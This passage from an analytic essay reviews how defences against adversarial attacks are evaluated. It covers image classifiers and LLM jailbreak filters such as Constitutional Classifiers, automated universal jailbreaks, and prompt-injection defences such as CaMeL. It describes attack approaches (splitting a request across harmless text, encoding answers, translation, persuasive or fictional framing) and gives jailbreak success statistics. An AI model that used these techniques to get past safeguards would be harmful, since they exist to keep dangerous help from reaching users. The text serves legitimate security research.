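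Simon Willison, a software developer, objected on his blog to counting only universal jailbreaks. He thought a partial jailbreak, which works on some of the questions, would also show a worrying gap. His objection is fair against the claim that the filters stop harmful information from getting out, but weaker against the narrower claim that they deny an amateur reliable help with a long project.

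### The successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter a request in pieces through a harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. The researchers therefore built an "exchange classifier" that reads question and answer together. To save computing power, the final system first screens traffic with a probe, a very simple classifier that uses signals the model has already computed. The probe flags roughly 5.5% of traffic, and only that portion goes to a larger classifier.

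In the next table, a break counts as serious if one attack got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight questions at least half as fully as an unguarded model would. Compute use is shown relative to the earlier design.

| System | Attempts | Serious breaks | Breaks per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100% |
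| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The saving in computation is very large. The gain in robustness is less certain than it looks from the table, because the final system had only one break. If it were no better than the earlier design, we would expect 3.7 breaks in 198,000 attempts, and one or none would still occur about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight breaks in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement, although the guarded models, questions and rewards differed between tests.

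Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. They found none for the two-stage version either, but according to a footnote, experts outside the reward programme succeeded with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme's result for the two-stage version therefore underestimated the worst case.

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) describes a test of the technique on three Claude models, using 25 harmful biology questions. One of the models was Sonnet 4.5, the model used in Cunningham and colleagues' final system. Between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier.

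The newer attack also reduced the models' capability by less than 5%. Attacks on the earlier design had often made the model less useful. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to a set of hard science questions, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. That loss gave some protection, most of which the newer attack removes. A success rate this high is enough to refute a claim that the filters can't be beaten, even with a sample of only 25 questions.

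### Hours instead of percentages

The AI Security Institute has tested the safeguards of most leading developers, and by late 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak for every one of them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert used a publicly known attack to defeat the first system's safeguards against biological misuse in ten minutes. Defeating the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and a new attack. Both attacks got answers to most of the forbidden questions.

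The improvement was uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of the Institute's red team, reported that jailbreaking one model took five hours for biological questions but about ten minutes for other harmful questions. Among recent models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies called hours a rough measure. They depend on one team's skill and prior knowledge, and nobody outside the Institute can repeat the tests because it doesn't name the models.

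More recent figures are scarce. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That is close to the best 2025 figures for biology, so strong protection may be spreading to other subjects, though this is a single case.

These results support the claim that newer systems are harder to attack, but not the idea that greater capability alone makes models safer. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a standard science test accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The Institute attributes the gains to the effort companies put into safeguards.

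A safeguard that takes seven hours to defeat can still help a company that runs a language model on its own computers. The company can watch for users who repeatedly set off the filters, block them and repair the weakness, and each extra hour gives it more chances to do so. Delay did not count as robustness for image defences, because an attacker with a copy of the model can keep trying unobserved. Monitoring, blocking and repair also stop working for a language model once its weights are public. The Institute found that anyone can then remove the model's trained refusals cheaply, and the developer can't repair copies on other people's computers.

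Even on a hosted system, the seven hours apply only to the first success. Other people can copy a universal jailbreak in minutes until the company fixes it, and automation makes the next one easier to find. The Institute accordingly makes a modest argument for strong safeguards, which is that they delay widespread misuse and give society time to prepare.

### Limiting what an agent can do

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others proposed in 2025, follows Carlini's advice to choose a different problem. It assumes that planted text will sometimes deceive a model, and limits what the deceived model can do.

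Suppose a user asks an agent to send yesterday's minutes to the person named in the meeting notes. One model receives only this request and writes a short program to open the notes, find the name, look up the address and send the file. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the notes and returns the name. Ordinary software runs the program, records where every value came from, and checks each action against written rules. If someone has planted a payment request in the notes, the agent won't make the payment, because the program has no payment step.

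This guarantee doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so more cleverly written text can't defeat it. A certificate for an image classifier shares this advantage and is just as narrow. Planted text can't add an action, but it can still supply a false value, such as the wrong person's name. The rules then have to stop the file from going to someone who shouldn't receive it. They can't keep false information out of a summary, and CaMeL doesn't protect against a user who wants to jailbreak the model. The guarantee also requires the software and the rules to be correct.

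The main drawback is reduced flexibility. An agent told to "do whatever this e-mail asks" can't plan before it reads the e-mail, and that is the kind of task an attacker would exploit. Somebody also has to write the rules, and if the rules often require the user's approval, the user may start approving actions without reading the requests. "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design", which introduced CaMeL, reports only a small drop in completed tasks, but the drop could be larger in work that depends more on what the agent reads.

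### Did cost prevent independent re-tests?

Schwinn and colleagues predicted in 2025 that researchers would not put language-model defences through the long series of re-tests that had exposed flaws in image defences. They expected many researchers to lack the means or the incentive, because language models are expensive to run and the attacks of the time were inefficient.

That prediction has largely failed for prompt injection. Two re-tests in 2025, one by Nasr and colleagues and one by Zhan and colleagues, together covered at most 18 different defences, while the four image studies took five years to cover 41. Smaller studies of prompt injection followed in 2026. Cost was less of an obstacle than expected, partly because language models became efficient attackers and partly because some researchers tested small models.

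The prediction may yet come true for the strongest systems, because many researchers may lack an attacker strong enough to expose the weaknesses of a model like Gemini 4 Argon. Most of the detailed figures on safeguards against jailbreaks come from Anthropic and a government institute, not universities.

Schwinn and colleagues also doubted that the failure of an unlimited attack would still be a useful warning sign. In early 2025, even unlimited automatic attacks often failed on language models with no defence. Attacks have improved since then, so testers can now use a version of this check by first showing that the attack beats the model without the defence.

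As another remedy, Schwinn and colleagues suggest training a model to reveal a key only when it receives a certain hidden input. The tester then knows that a successful attack exists and can recognise one by checking for the key, without having to judge whether the output is harmful. Zimmermann and colleagues do the same for images by planting adversarial examples.

### Can a language model judge the result?

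Researchers can't read every answer from thousands of jailbreak attempts, so they usually use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an attack succeeded. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the results depend on how success is judged. They ran eight kinds of attack on three small open models with 50 harmful requests, and assessed the answers in three ways. Keyword matching counts an answer as a success if it contains no standard phrase of refusal. A trained classifier scores how risky the answer is. The LLM judge scores how specific and convincing the answer is, and gives zero for a refusal.

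| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The translation attack ranked first under two of the methods and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of its final answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those answers contained no refusal but weren't harmful. The table doesn't show that the LLM judge is right elsewhere, since nobody had labelled all the answers by hand. The models were also small and fairly old, so the size of the differences may not carry over to current models.

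The number of attempts matters as much as the judge. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 50 plain requests 100 times, without any attack. A single attempt had never succeeded under any of the three methods, but over 100 attempts the success rate was 100% by keyword matching and 50% by the LLM judge.

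The same formula applies to a judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 2% of harmless answers as harmful, independently of one another. With 100 answers to each request, the attack would appear to succeed on 87% of the requests even if the model never said anything harmful. Researchers therefore have to check the judge on the whole procedure, including the choice of the best answer from many, because a small error rate on single answers is not enough.

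Errors can also make a defence look better than it is. Rando and colleagues point out that if a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, the two will tend to miss the same harmful answers, and the defence will look nearly perfect. Some attacks also work on the judge.

A judge with a narrower task can do better. Anthropic's grader for the public test compared each answer with an unguarded model's answer to the same question. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic estimated that a repeat run would have changed only 0.26% of all results. This estimate measures only the effect of the refusals and not how often an expert would agree with the grader.

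No common standard has emerged. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), which reviewed 373 studies, found that developers of leading models use different attackers, numbers of attempts and judges, which makes their safety results hard to compare.

### Which lessons carry over

| Lesson from image defences | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Design the attack for the finished defence | Whole | Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones against most defences |
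| Test the complete system | Whole | Filters and the software around them can fail separately |
| A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness | Whole | Anthropic's paid testers found no universal jailbreak of the two-stage filters, but outside experts did |
| Assume the attacker knows the design | In part | It is still the right test, but secrecy and monitoring can slow attacks on a hosted model |
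| Delay doesn't count as protection | In part | It helps a company that can watch and repair its system, but not once the weights are public |
| An unlimited attack should always succeed | In part | Testers must first show that the attack beats the undefended model |
| Look for hidden gradients | In part | Many strong attacks on text don't use gradients |
| Detectors rarely help | In part | Filters can read the meaning of an answer and raise the attacker's costs, but attackers still get past them |
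| Prove that small changes are harmless | In part | Text attacks have no natural size limit, but a proof can cover an agent's actions |
| Compare defences at the same ε | Not at all | Text has no agreed budget, and counting attempts is only a rough substitute |
| A program can check success exactly | Not for jailbreaks | Harm needs a judge, though a program can often check an agent's actions |

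## Is the record a reliable guide to a new defence?

The re-tests give readers good reason to expect the next defence to fail, and it is tempting to turn that expectation into a number. Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen in 2020, which makes twenty failures out of twenty. A forecast of 100% would be too strong, since it would mean that no defence could ever work. A common remedy is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened in s of n trials, and we know nothing else about it, the rule puts the probability that it happens next time at

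(s + 1)/(n + 2).

The rule starts by treating every failure rate p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Twenty failures in a row have probability p²⁰, so high rates gain weight and low ones lose it. The weighted average of p is then

∫p²¹ dp / ∫p²⁰ dp = (1/22)/(1/21) = 21/22 ≈ 95%.

By this estimate, a new defence has about a 5% chance of doing roughly what its inventors claim under their own threat model.

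The 95% forecast rests on a wrong count, because it leaves out two of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined. Those two held up, so omitting them selects the sample by its result. With them included, the record is 20 failures out of 22, and the rule gives a 21/24, or 87.5%, chance that the next defence will fail. The chance that it is sound rises from about 5% to 12.5%. Adding the studies of 2017 and 2022 makes the record 39 failures out of 41 and raises the forecast to 93%.

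None of these figures is precise. For 20 failures out of 22, the same method gives a 95% probability that the underlying failure rate lies between 72% and 97%. Even that range assumes, wrongly, that the re-tested defences were a random sample of independent cases from the same population as the next defence.

### What distorts the count

The recorded failure rate may be too high, because attackers choose which defences to test. Carlini describes the thirteen from 2020 as defences that "looked interesting". If they looked interesting because an expert could already see a flaw in them, they would fail more often than defences in general.

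Conference reviewers also chose among the defences, before attackers did, and the effect of their choices is harder to judge. Carlini writes that many defences posted as preprints have obvious flaws and never get accepted. A sample of accepted papers leaves these out, so it understates the failure rate among all proposed defences. But he also complains that reviewers favour papers claiming very high accuracy under every threat model, which he considers wrong claims, and reject good papers with narrower ones. If he is right, accepted papers fail more often than careful work does. He gives no figures for either effect.

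The 2018 study largely avoids the problem of chosen targets, because it covered every paper at one conference that met its criteria. Seven of the nine defences failed, which gives a Laplace estimate of 8/11, or 73%, for the failure rate. The criteria excluded three other defences. The failure rate for all twelve would be 7/12 (58%) if none of those three failed and 10/12 (83%) if all of them did.

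Few people publish failed attacks, which also biases the record. Suppose attackers try to break 100 defences and succeed with 60. If they publish every success but only 10 of the 40 failures, readers see 60 breaks in 70 attempts, a rate of 86% instead of 60%. This bias affects informal tallies of broken defences more than the batch studies, because Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they had initially selected, and Athalye and colleagues reported the two that survived.

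Some successful attacks also go unpublished. According to Carlini and colleagues, researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a contribution, so attack papers tend to cover many defences at once. Someone who breaks just one may never write it up. The tally of broken defences is therefore too low, and a defence with no published break has not necessarily withstood any attacks.

Most defences have never had an independent re-test. The four studies covered 41, while the census for AutoAdvExBench found 211 distinct defences with public code. Even if all 41 were among the 211, the share of unsound defences could be anywhere from 18% (if only the 39 known failures are unsound) to 99% (if all but the two survivors are). Narrowing that range requires assuming that the untested defences resemble the tested ones. That seems to me a reasonable working assumption for defences of the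 same kind, but the failure rate among tested defences could overstate or understate the rate among the rest.

Laplace's rule also treats each failure as independent evidence, but many of the failures had the same cause. All seven defences broken in 2018 relied on obfuscated gradients. Tramèr and colleagues tried to avoid such repetition, but found afterwards that some of the thirteen defences they studied could fail in similar ways. If the twenty failures amount to only five independent ones, the rule gives 6/7, or 86%. If they amount to one, it gives 2/3, or 67%. The 95% estimate is therefore too high for a defence that works in a new way, and too low for one that obfuscates gradients again.

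The attackers overlap too. Carlini co-wrote three of the four studies, and those three cover 32 of the 41 defences. The successful attacks still stand, since anyone can check an adversarial image. But if he and his collaborators overlook the same kinds of attack, a defence that survived their tests may still be unsound, and the record would then understate the failure rate.

A defence counts as "broken" even if it lost only part of its reported accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues were testing whether the original evaluations were adequate, and did not try to reduce every accuracy to zero. A reader who wants to know only whether a defence does any good at all should expect fewer failures. Six of the nine defences from 2018 failed completely, which lowers the estimated failure rate for that group from 73% to 64%. The change is smaller for the thirteen from 2020, because the attacks brought most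 of them down to the accuracy of a model without the defence.

Some of these corrections raise the estimated failure rate and others lower it, and nobody has measured most of them. For an uncertified image defence with a new mechanism and an ordinary evaluation, any estimate between 70% and the high nineties is defensible. The evidence does not support a figure as precise as 95%.

### Which defences is it like?

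A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in some group, and the group used for a forecast is called the reference class. Every new defence belongs to many possible classes, and they give very different answers:

| Reference class | Fell short of the claim | Laplace estimate for the next one |
|---|---|---|
| All defences in the four studies | 39 of 41 | 93% |
| Uncertified white-box defences at ICLR 2018 | 7 of 9 | 73% |
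| The four studies without the two surviving forms of adversarial training | 39 of 39 | 98% |
| The two surviving forms of adversarial training | 0 of 2 | 25% |

The last two rows are partly circular, since the classes are defined by which defences survived. Two cases are also very little evidence, and the 25% comes mostly from the rule's starting assumption. The better argument for treating adversarial training separately is its later record. Many more people attacked it and its variants, and in 2022 Zimmermann and colleagues could still write that only these defences had stood the test of time.

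The failure rate also depends on how variants of a defence are counted. For AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues deliberately kept only one or a few of the dozens of variants of adversarial training. Suppose twenty mechanisms, each from one paper, have been broken, while thirty papers on versions of adversarial training hold up. Then 20 of 21 ideas have failed (95%), but only 20 of 50 papers (40%). A reader assessing an idea nobody has tried before needs the rate by idea, whereas the rate by paper applies to a robustness paper picked at random.

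There is evidence that the choice of class matters this much. Croce and Hein's sample of 49 deterministic models included many adversarially trained ones, and AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy by more than ten points for only 13 of the 49. That count is a lower bound on the serious failures, because AutoAttack doesn't adapt to the defence, but it is still far below 39 of 41.

Calling a defence adversarial training isn't enough to put it in the safer class, since thermometer encoding and k-Winners-Take-All both made adversarial training less effective when combined with it. Changing the training schedule or adding training data still produces an ordinary differentiable network, but adding a component may not.

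The forecast should also depend on the size of the claim. Cascade adversarial training survived with a claim of 16% accuracy, but the same network would have counted as broken if its inventors had claimed 60%. So if a team reports a small gain in a restricted threat model, we should start with a higher estimate that its defence will hold up than if it reports a large improvement over the best known models.

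This record is almost irrelevant to certified defences, because the failure of other defences doesn't weaken a proof. But *Position* argues that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" may lead users to expect too much. A sceptic should therefore ask whether the certificate covers a useful range of changes to the input, and whether anyone has checked the code.

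The figures can't simply be applied to language models either. The largest re-test of language model defences left out designs such as CaMeL, so the failures it found are good reason to doubt a new filter, but not a new system like CaMeL.

### What passing a test should change

A base rate is only a starting point. Bayes's rule describes how far new evidence should move it. Let P be the prior, meaning the probability that a defence is sound before anyone looks at the test result. Let a be the share of sound defences that pass the test, and b the share of unsound ones that do. After a pass, the probability that the defence is sound is

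P·a / (P·a + (1 − P)·b).

As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 2,000 new defences (5%) are sound. A weak test passes 90% of the sound defences and 50% of the unsound ones, which is 90 sound and 950 unsound. A defence that passes therefore has a 90/1,040 chance of being sound, or about 9%. A strong test also passes 90% of the sound defences but only 5% of the unsound ones, which is 90 sound and 95 unsound. A defence that passes this test has a 90/185 chance of being sound, or about 49%.

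Both tests are equally kind to sound defences. The entire difference comes from how often an unsound defence gets through, which is exactly what a paper's accuracy figure doesn't reveal. Here is the same calculation for other priors taken from the estimates above:

| Prior chance that the defence is sound | After passing the weak test | After passing the strong test |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% (39 failures of 39) | 4% | 31% |
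| 5% (20 of 20) | 9% | 49% |
| 12.5% (20 of 22) | 20% | 72% |
| 27% (7 of 9) | 40% | 87% |
| 75% (0 of 2) | 84% | 98% |

For any plausible prior on a new mechanism, passing the weak test leaves the defence with less than a 50% chance of being robust. Passing the strong test raises that chance to at least 50% in most rows, so people who disagree about the prior would gain more from a better test than from arguing about the record.

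A weak test that lets half of the unsound defences through is a reasonably fair description of much published testing. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the original evaluations of thirteen defences and found that eleven used attacks too weak to support the claims. All thirteen defences turned out to be unsound, so the sample can't show how often sound ones pass.

One easy mistake with this calculation is to count the same evidence twice. Nearly all the defences in the record had passed some test by their inventors before publication, so the base rate already accounts for such results. If a new paper offers only the usual kind of evaluation, the estimate should stay at 5% rather than rise to 9%. It should rise only if the paper offers evidence that the failed defences lacked.

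The other mistake is to treat tests as independent when they aren't. Two independent passes on the strong test would raise the 5% to about 94%. But if both attacks follow the gradient and the defence hides it, both will fail for the same reason, and the second pass adds almost no evidence.

### A test case: "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) reported accuracies that would have put its new mechanism among the best defences known. Without adversarial training, it reached about 72% under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Light adversarial training raised this to 78% and 51%, by the paper's count 5 and 9 points above the previous records.

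The defence makes four copies of the image at resolutions from 32×32 down to 4×4, adds random noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and colour, and gives the network all four at once. It then predicts a label from several layers inside the network, because an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from dog to car often leaves the predictions from earlier layers as dog.

The defence combines these answers using the median or a similar statistic, because one badly fooled layer could dominate an average. Suppose five layers score "car" at 9, 2, 1, 1 and 0, and "dog" at 0, 2, 2, 3 and 2. Averaging gives "car" (2.6 against 1.8), while the median, or middle value, gives "dog" (2 against 1). The full method, CrossMax, first adjusts the scores so that no layer and no label dominates, then takes the median or the k-th highest score for each label.

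The 2024 essay *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* announced the work on an AI alignment forum and claimed robustness at or above the state of the art with 100 to 1,000 times less computation. Commenters called the results "very cool" and the approach elegant. One asked whether the model was publicly available, but none asked about an adaptive attack.

The record of earlier defences gave reasons to doubt the claim. The defence adds random noise, and its combination rule keeps changing which layer decides the score. Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented these changes as an advantage because the attacker has to keep adjusting to them, but such changes also tend to make gradients useless. The headline figures came from AutoAttack, whose fixed attacks are least informative for defences like this. On the illustrative numbers, a reader should have put the chance that the claim was sound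 below 10%.

The defence had one piece of evidence that most failed defences lacked. The changes that attacks made to images looked to people like the target class instead of noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model with this property will usually be robust. That hypothesis is reasonable and justified a somewhat more favourable estimate than the base rate, though nobody had established how often it holds.

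In November 2024, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, by Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, reported that the multi-resolution self-ensemble defence masked its gradients and that an adaptive attack left it with almost no accuracy. Carlini and Tramèr were both on the team. But the attack had a bug, which Fort found when he couldn't reproduce the result (*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, 2025). The attack ran in up to twenty rounds, and each round applied the perturbation limit to the previous round's output instead of the original image. The total change was 8/255 after one round, about 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after three, and it could reach 160/255, twenty times the limit. Zhang agreed with Fort by e-mail, and Tramèr apologised in public.

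Zhang and colleagues corrected the attack and published new figures in February 2025. Under the corrected attack, accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The defence is therefore broken, though less completely than the first version had suggested.

Fort objects that the team attacked a demonstration model from a public notebook. With a stronger version that uses all 54 layers of a larger network, he measured over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under a correctly limited attack. The 62% starting point on CIFAR-10 is also ten points below the 72% that the paper reported without adversarial training, which suggests that the re-test did not cover the strongest version. But he calls his CIFAR-100 figure preliminary, it is an upper bound like any other measured accuracy, and it is less than half of the original 48%. His reply is good support for the claim that some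 robustness remains, but not for the claim that made the paper exciting.

He also argues that some successful attacks aren't really the model's mistakes. At a lecture in Lausanne, he showed the audience two attacked pictures with a short list of labels, and most people agreed with the model, calling a house a "road" and a sea a "mountain". Two selected pictures are a very small sample, and a short list of answers can steer people. Bartoldson and colleagues used a larger sample and judged that attacks on their CIFAR-10 model had made about 7% of all test images invalid. The share might differ for another model, but 7% is far too small to explain a fall from 62% to 11%.

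As of July 2026, ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, still listed the defence only as a 2024 workshop paper. A reader who relied on the low prior would therefore have done well here. But this is one case, and an outcome already expected with a probability of 90% or more is weak evidence that the estimate was right.

I find the bug more instructive. It is the second known case, after stochastic activation pruning, in which leading experts published a faulty attack and a wrong figure for a defence's remaining robustness. Both times, a corrected attack still broke the defence. But nobody knows how many other re-tests contain errors that the defence's inventor never looked for, and such errors make the record of defences look worse than it is. Readers who expect every defence to fail are the least likely to check an attack that seems to confirm this.

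### Ideas dismissed too soon

Zhang and colleagues do not treat this record as a reason to stop proposing new defences. They point out that both standard and fast adversarial training revived ideas that researchers had "incorrectly dismissed".

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on examples from a one-step attack in 2014, but by 2017 many researchers had turned to detectors. Anyone who assumed then that new defences were very likely to fail would have ruled out adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues went on to make work by using a stronger attack during training. Fast adversarial training returned to one-step attacks despite the risk of catastrophic overfitting, and with safeguards it now nearly matches Mądry and colleagues' slower method on a small network.

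The two revivals show that a successful attack refutes a particular version of an idea, with particular training and settings, and that the next version may lack the fault. They don't show that 5% is too low. Both come from the same family, and people remember them because they succeeded. Nobody has counted the ideas that were rightly dismissed, but there are surely many more of those.

Tramèr and colleagues make the same reservation about the thirteen defences they studied. They say they don't claim the techniques have no merit, and that some versions may well improve robustness, provided a strong adaptive evaluation supports this. One of the thirteen, a group of networks based on error-correcting codes, has since been revised. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) investigated why earlier versions had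 so little robustness, changed the architecture and added a form of adversarial training designed for it. They report that such groups resist adaptive attacks better than ordinary groups of networks. This result comes from their own tests and needs an independent check, but the 2020 break was of an earlier design and doesn't show whether the new one is robust.

### How much scepticism is fair

Zimmermann and colleagues compare a new defence to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A mathematician who finds an error in a proof can reject it without finding a counterexample to the theorem. The theorem may still be true, but it remains unproven. The researchers argue that a defence should likewise be presumed not robust, and that a flaw in its evaluation should be enough to withhold belief, even if no one has produced an adversarial image that fools it.

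This puts the burden of proof on the inventors, whether one thinks 3% or 30% of new defences are sound. The base rate does affect how much evidence is enough. Because so many earlier defences have failed, a new one needs to pass a test that unsound defences very rarely pass, and Zhang and colleagues likewise ask for a high degree of evidence. Until such a test exists, a reader is entitled to disbelieve the headline figure, and a company not to rely on the defence.

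A low prior probability that a new defence works doesn't justify calling it broken before anyone has broken it. A flawed evaluation leaves open whether the defence works, while a successful attack shows that it doesn't. The low prior also doesn't justify demanding the same evidence for every paper. A certified defence needs its proof and code checked, and a modest variant of adversarial training needs less evidence than a mechanism that claims to replace adversarial training.

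The record certainly doesn't justify rejecting a paper unread. In the illustration above, that policy would reject all 100 sound defences among the 2,000, while the strong test would reject only ten of them. Testing is also fairly quick, at least for images. Carlini said in 2024 that he could judge an image defence in two days. At that rate, an expert could test twenty defences in about forty days. With a 5% prior and the illustrative pass rates, about two of them would pass, and about one of those would be sound. If that defence really offered top robustness for a hundredth of the computation, finding it would be well worth forty days of work.

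Rejecting new defences without reading them would also make the record less reliable. Sound defences would never be counted as survivors, so the recorded failure rate would stay close to 100% however much defences improved.

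## How a new defence should be evaluated

To convince others that a defence works, its inventors have to try hard to break it themselves and describe the attempt in enough detail for readers to judge it. Most of the established advice on how to do this comes from two works. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a guide that includes a checklist of common faults. A year later, Tramèr and colleagues described how they developed each of their thirteen attacks, including the ideas that failed.

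### The procedure

1. State a claim that an attack could refute. It needs an accuracy figure, a dataset, a perturbation budget and a description of what the attacker knows. Sabre's inventors wrote that it was nearly as robust against adaptive attacks as against weak ones, but they told Carlini that they meant only the attacks in their paper. No new attack could count against a claim like that.

2. Freeze the defence. Save the code, the trained weights and the settings, and choose the test images before attacking. After adding rounding to two later versions of their code, Sabre's inventors published one without it and said that this one matched the paper. After that, nobody could tell which defence the published figures described.

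3. List the ways the defence could fail. Write the list before designing an attack, so that each attack tests a definite guess. It should include whatever broke similar defences. Sabre's inventors compared it with ME-Net, which they knew someone had already broken, but never tried the attack that broke it.

4. Attack the whole defence with the simplest loss that suits it. The loss should rise only when the attack gets closer to success. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were consistently simpler than the inventors' own, and they added complexity only when a simpler attack failed. When a simple attack fails, it is easier to find out why.

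5. Change the loss or the optimiser when an attack stalls, preferably one thing at a time, so that each result reveals what was in the way. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, began with the 61.8% accuracy that AutoAttack had left on CIFAR-10. PGD with 500 steps left 54.0%. They then made the adversarial images on a copy of the network that took a plain average of its layers' answers, and tried them on the real defence, which left 32.6%. Averaging gradients over the defence's random numbers left 27.5%. More steps, more averaging and a different loss left 11.3%.

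6. Run diagnostic tests on the attack, because a broken attack and a robust defence produce the same high accuracy. Doubling the number of steps should no longer help, and an attack with no limit on the change should always succeed. When Zhang and colleagues planted adversarial examples in the defended network, the original evaluation's attack passed the test only 60% of the time. They also recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program, a precaution they adopted after the bug in their first attack.

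7. Attack again after every change to the defence. On Sabre's fourth version, the inventors' own PGD attack raised accuracy to 100%. Carlini added a minus sign so that the attack stepped the other way, and accuracy fell to 4%. His earlier breaks had each needed a different edit.

### Combining attacks image by image

Suppose a team tests a classifier on ten images with two attacks, A and B. Each attack fools four images and leaves 60% accuracy.

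| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right | 60% |
| Attack B | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | 60% |
| Better attack for each image | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | 20% |

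A real attacker can run both attacks on every image and keep whichever works. Only images 9 and 10 survive that, so the robust accuracy is at most 20%. In symbols, let c(a, x) be 1 if the classifier still labels image x correctly under attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. The figure to report for n images is

(1/n) · Σₓ minₐ c(a, x).

Averaging each attack's results over the images and then taking the minimum would give 60%. That would have been correct if both attacks had fooled the same four images, but the two averages are the same in either case. Teams should therefore publish the result for every image under every attack.

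The difference is often small. Carlini and colleagues say that the strongest attack alone usually comes close to the combined figure. Zhang and colleagues' two best attacks, for example, left 11.3% and 13.8% separately and 10.9% together. The difference can be much larger when the attacks fail for different reasons.

Some randomised defences occasionally mislabel even an unaltered image, so a wrong label on an altered image may be a random error rather than a successful attack. The tester should save each altered image and try it again with fresh random numbers, unless the threat model allows the attacker repeated attempts. If it does, errors on unaltered images also count against the defence.

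### The checklist and the six themes

Carlini and colleagues warn that the items on their checklist are "neither necessary nor sufficient", since a useless defence could satisfy all of them and some of the strongest defences don't satisfy them all. The most serious faults on the list are describing the threat model vaguely, not testing against an adaptive attack, not releasing the code and models, and not reporting the model's accuracy when it isn't under attack.

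Tramèr and colleagues drew six themes from their re-tests, along with a general rule to keep attacks simple. The table shows how many of the thirteen defences illustrated each theme.

| Theme | Defences |
|---|---|
| Attack the full defence, or something very close to it | 7 |
| Find the parts that matter and target them | 6 |
| Choose an objective that makes the attack easier | 6 |
| Make sure the loss tracks success | 5 |
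| Try different ways of optimising the same loss | 5 |
| Use a strong adaptive attack in adversarial training | 3 |

Later work has revised several items on the checklist. Carlini and colleagues suggested attacking a substitute model as similar as possible to the defended one. Tramèr and colleagues found that a separately trained copy is usually too different, even with the same architecture. Zhang and colleagues had more success using the defended network itself as the substitute, after replacing the part that obstructed the attack.

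The checklist also recommends testing new attacks on deliberately broken models, but only as a special case. Zimmermann and colleagues turned this idea into a practical test, so it belongs among the main checks. Black-box attacks should do worse than white-box ones, and it is still a useful warning sign when they don't, but a small exception doesn't prove that a defence hides its gradients. A ticked "adaptive attack" box now means little by itself, because ten of the thirteen papers from the 2020 re-test could have ticked it.

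The themes have held up better, except for the accompanying claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Language-model agents have since broken some defences without human help.

### What to add for language models

Both people and programs should attack the system, and the people should know how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues recommend this to companies, although the participants in their own competition did not know how the defences worked. Nasr and colleagues suggest that academic teams spend time attacking their own defences by hand and publish them in a form that others can easily query.

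A single success rate also doesn't show how much effort the attack took. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) compare a model that complies with a harmful request at once with one that complies on the tenth attempt. After ten attempts, both have a 100% attack success rate. The paper therefore plots success against the computation used so far, and uses the plot to find how much computation it takes for half of the requests to succeed.

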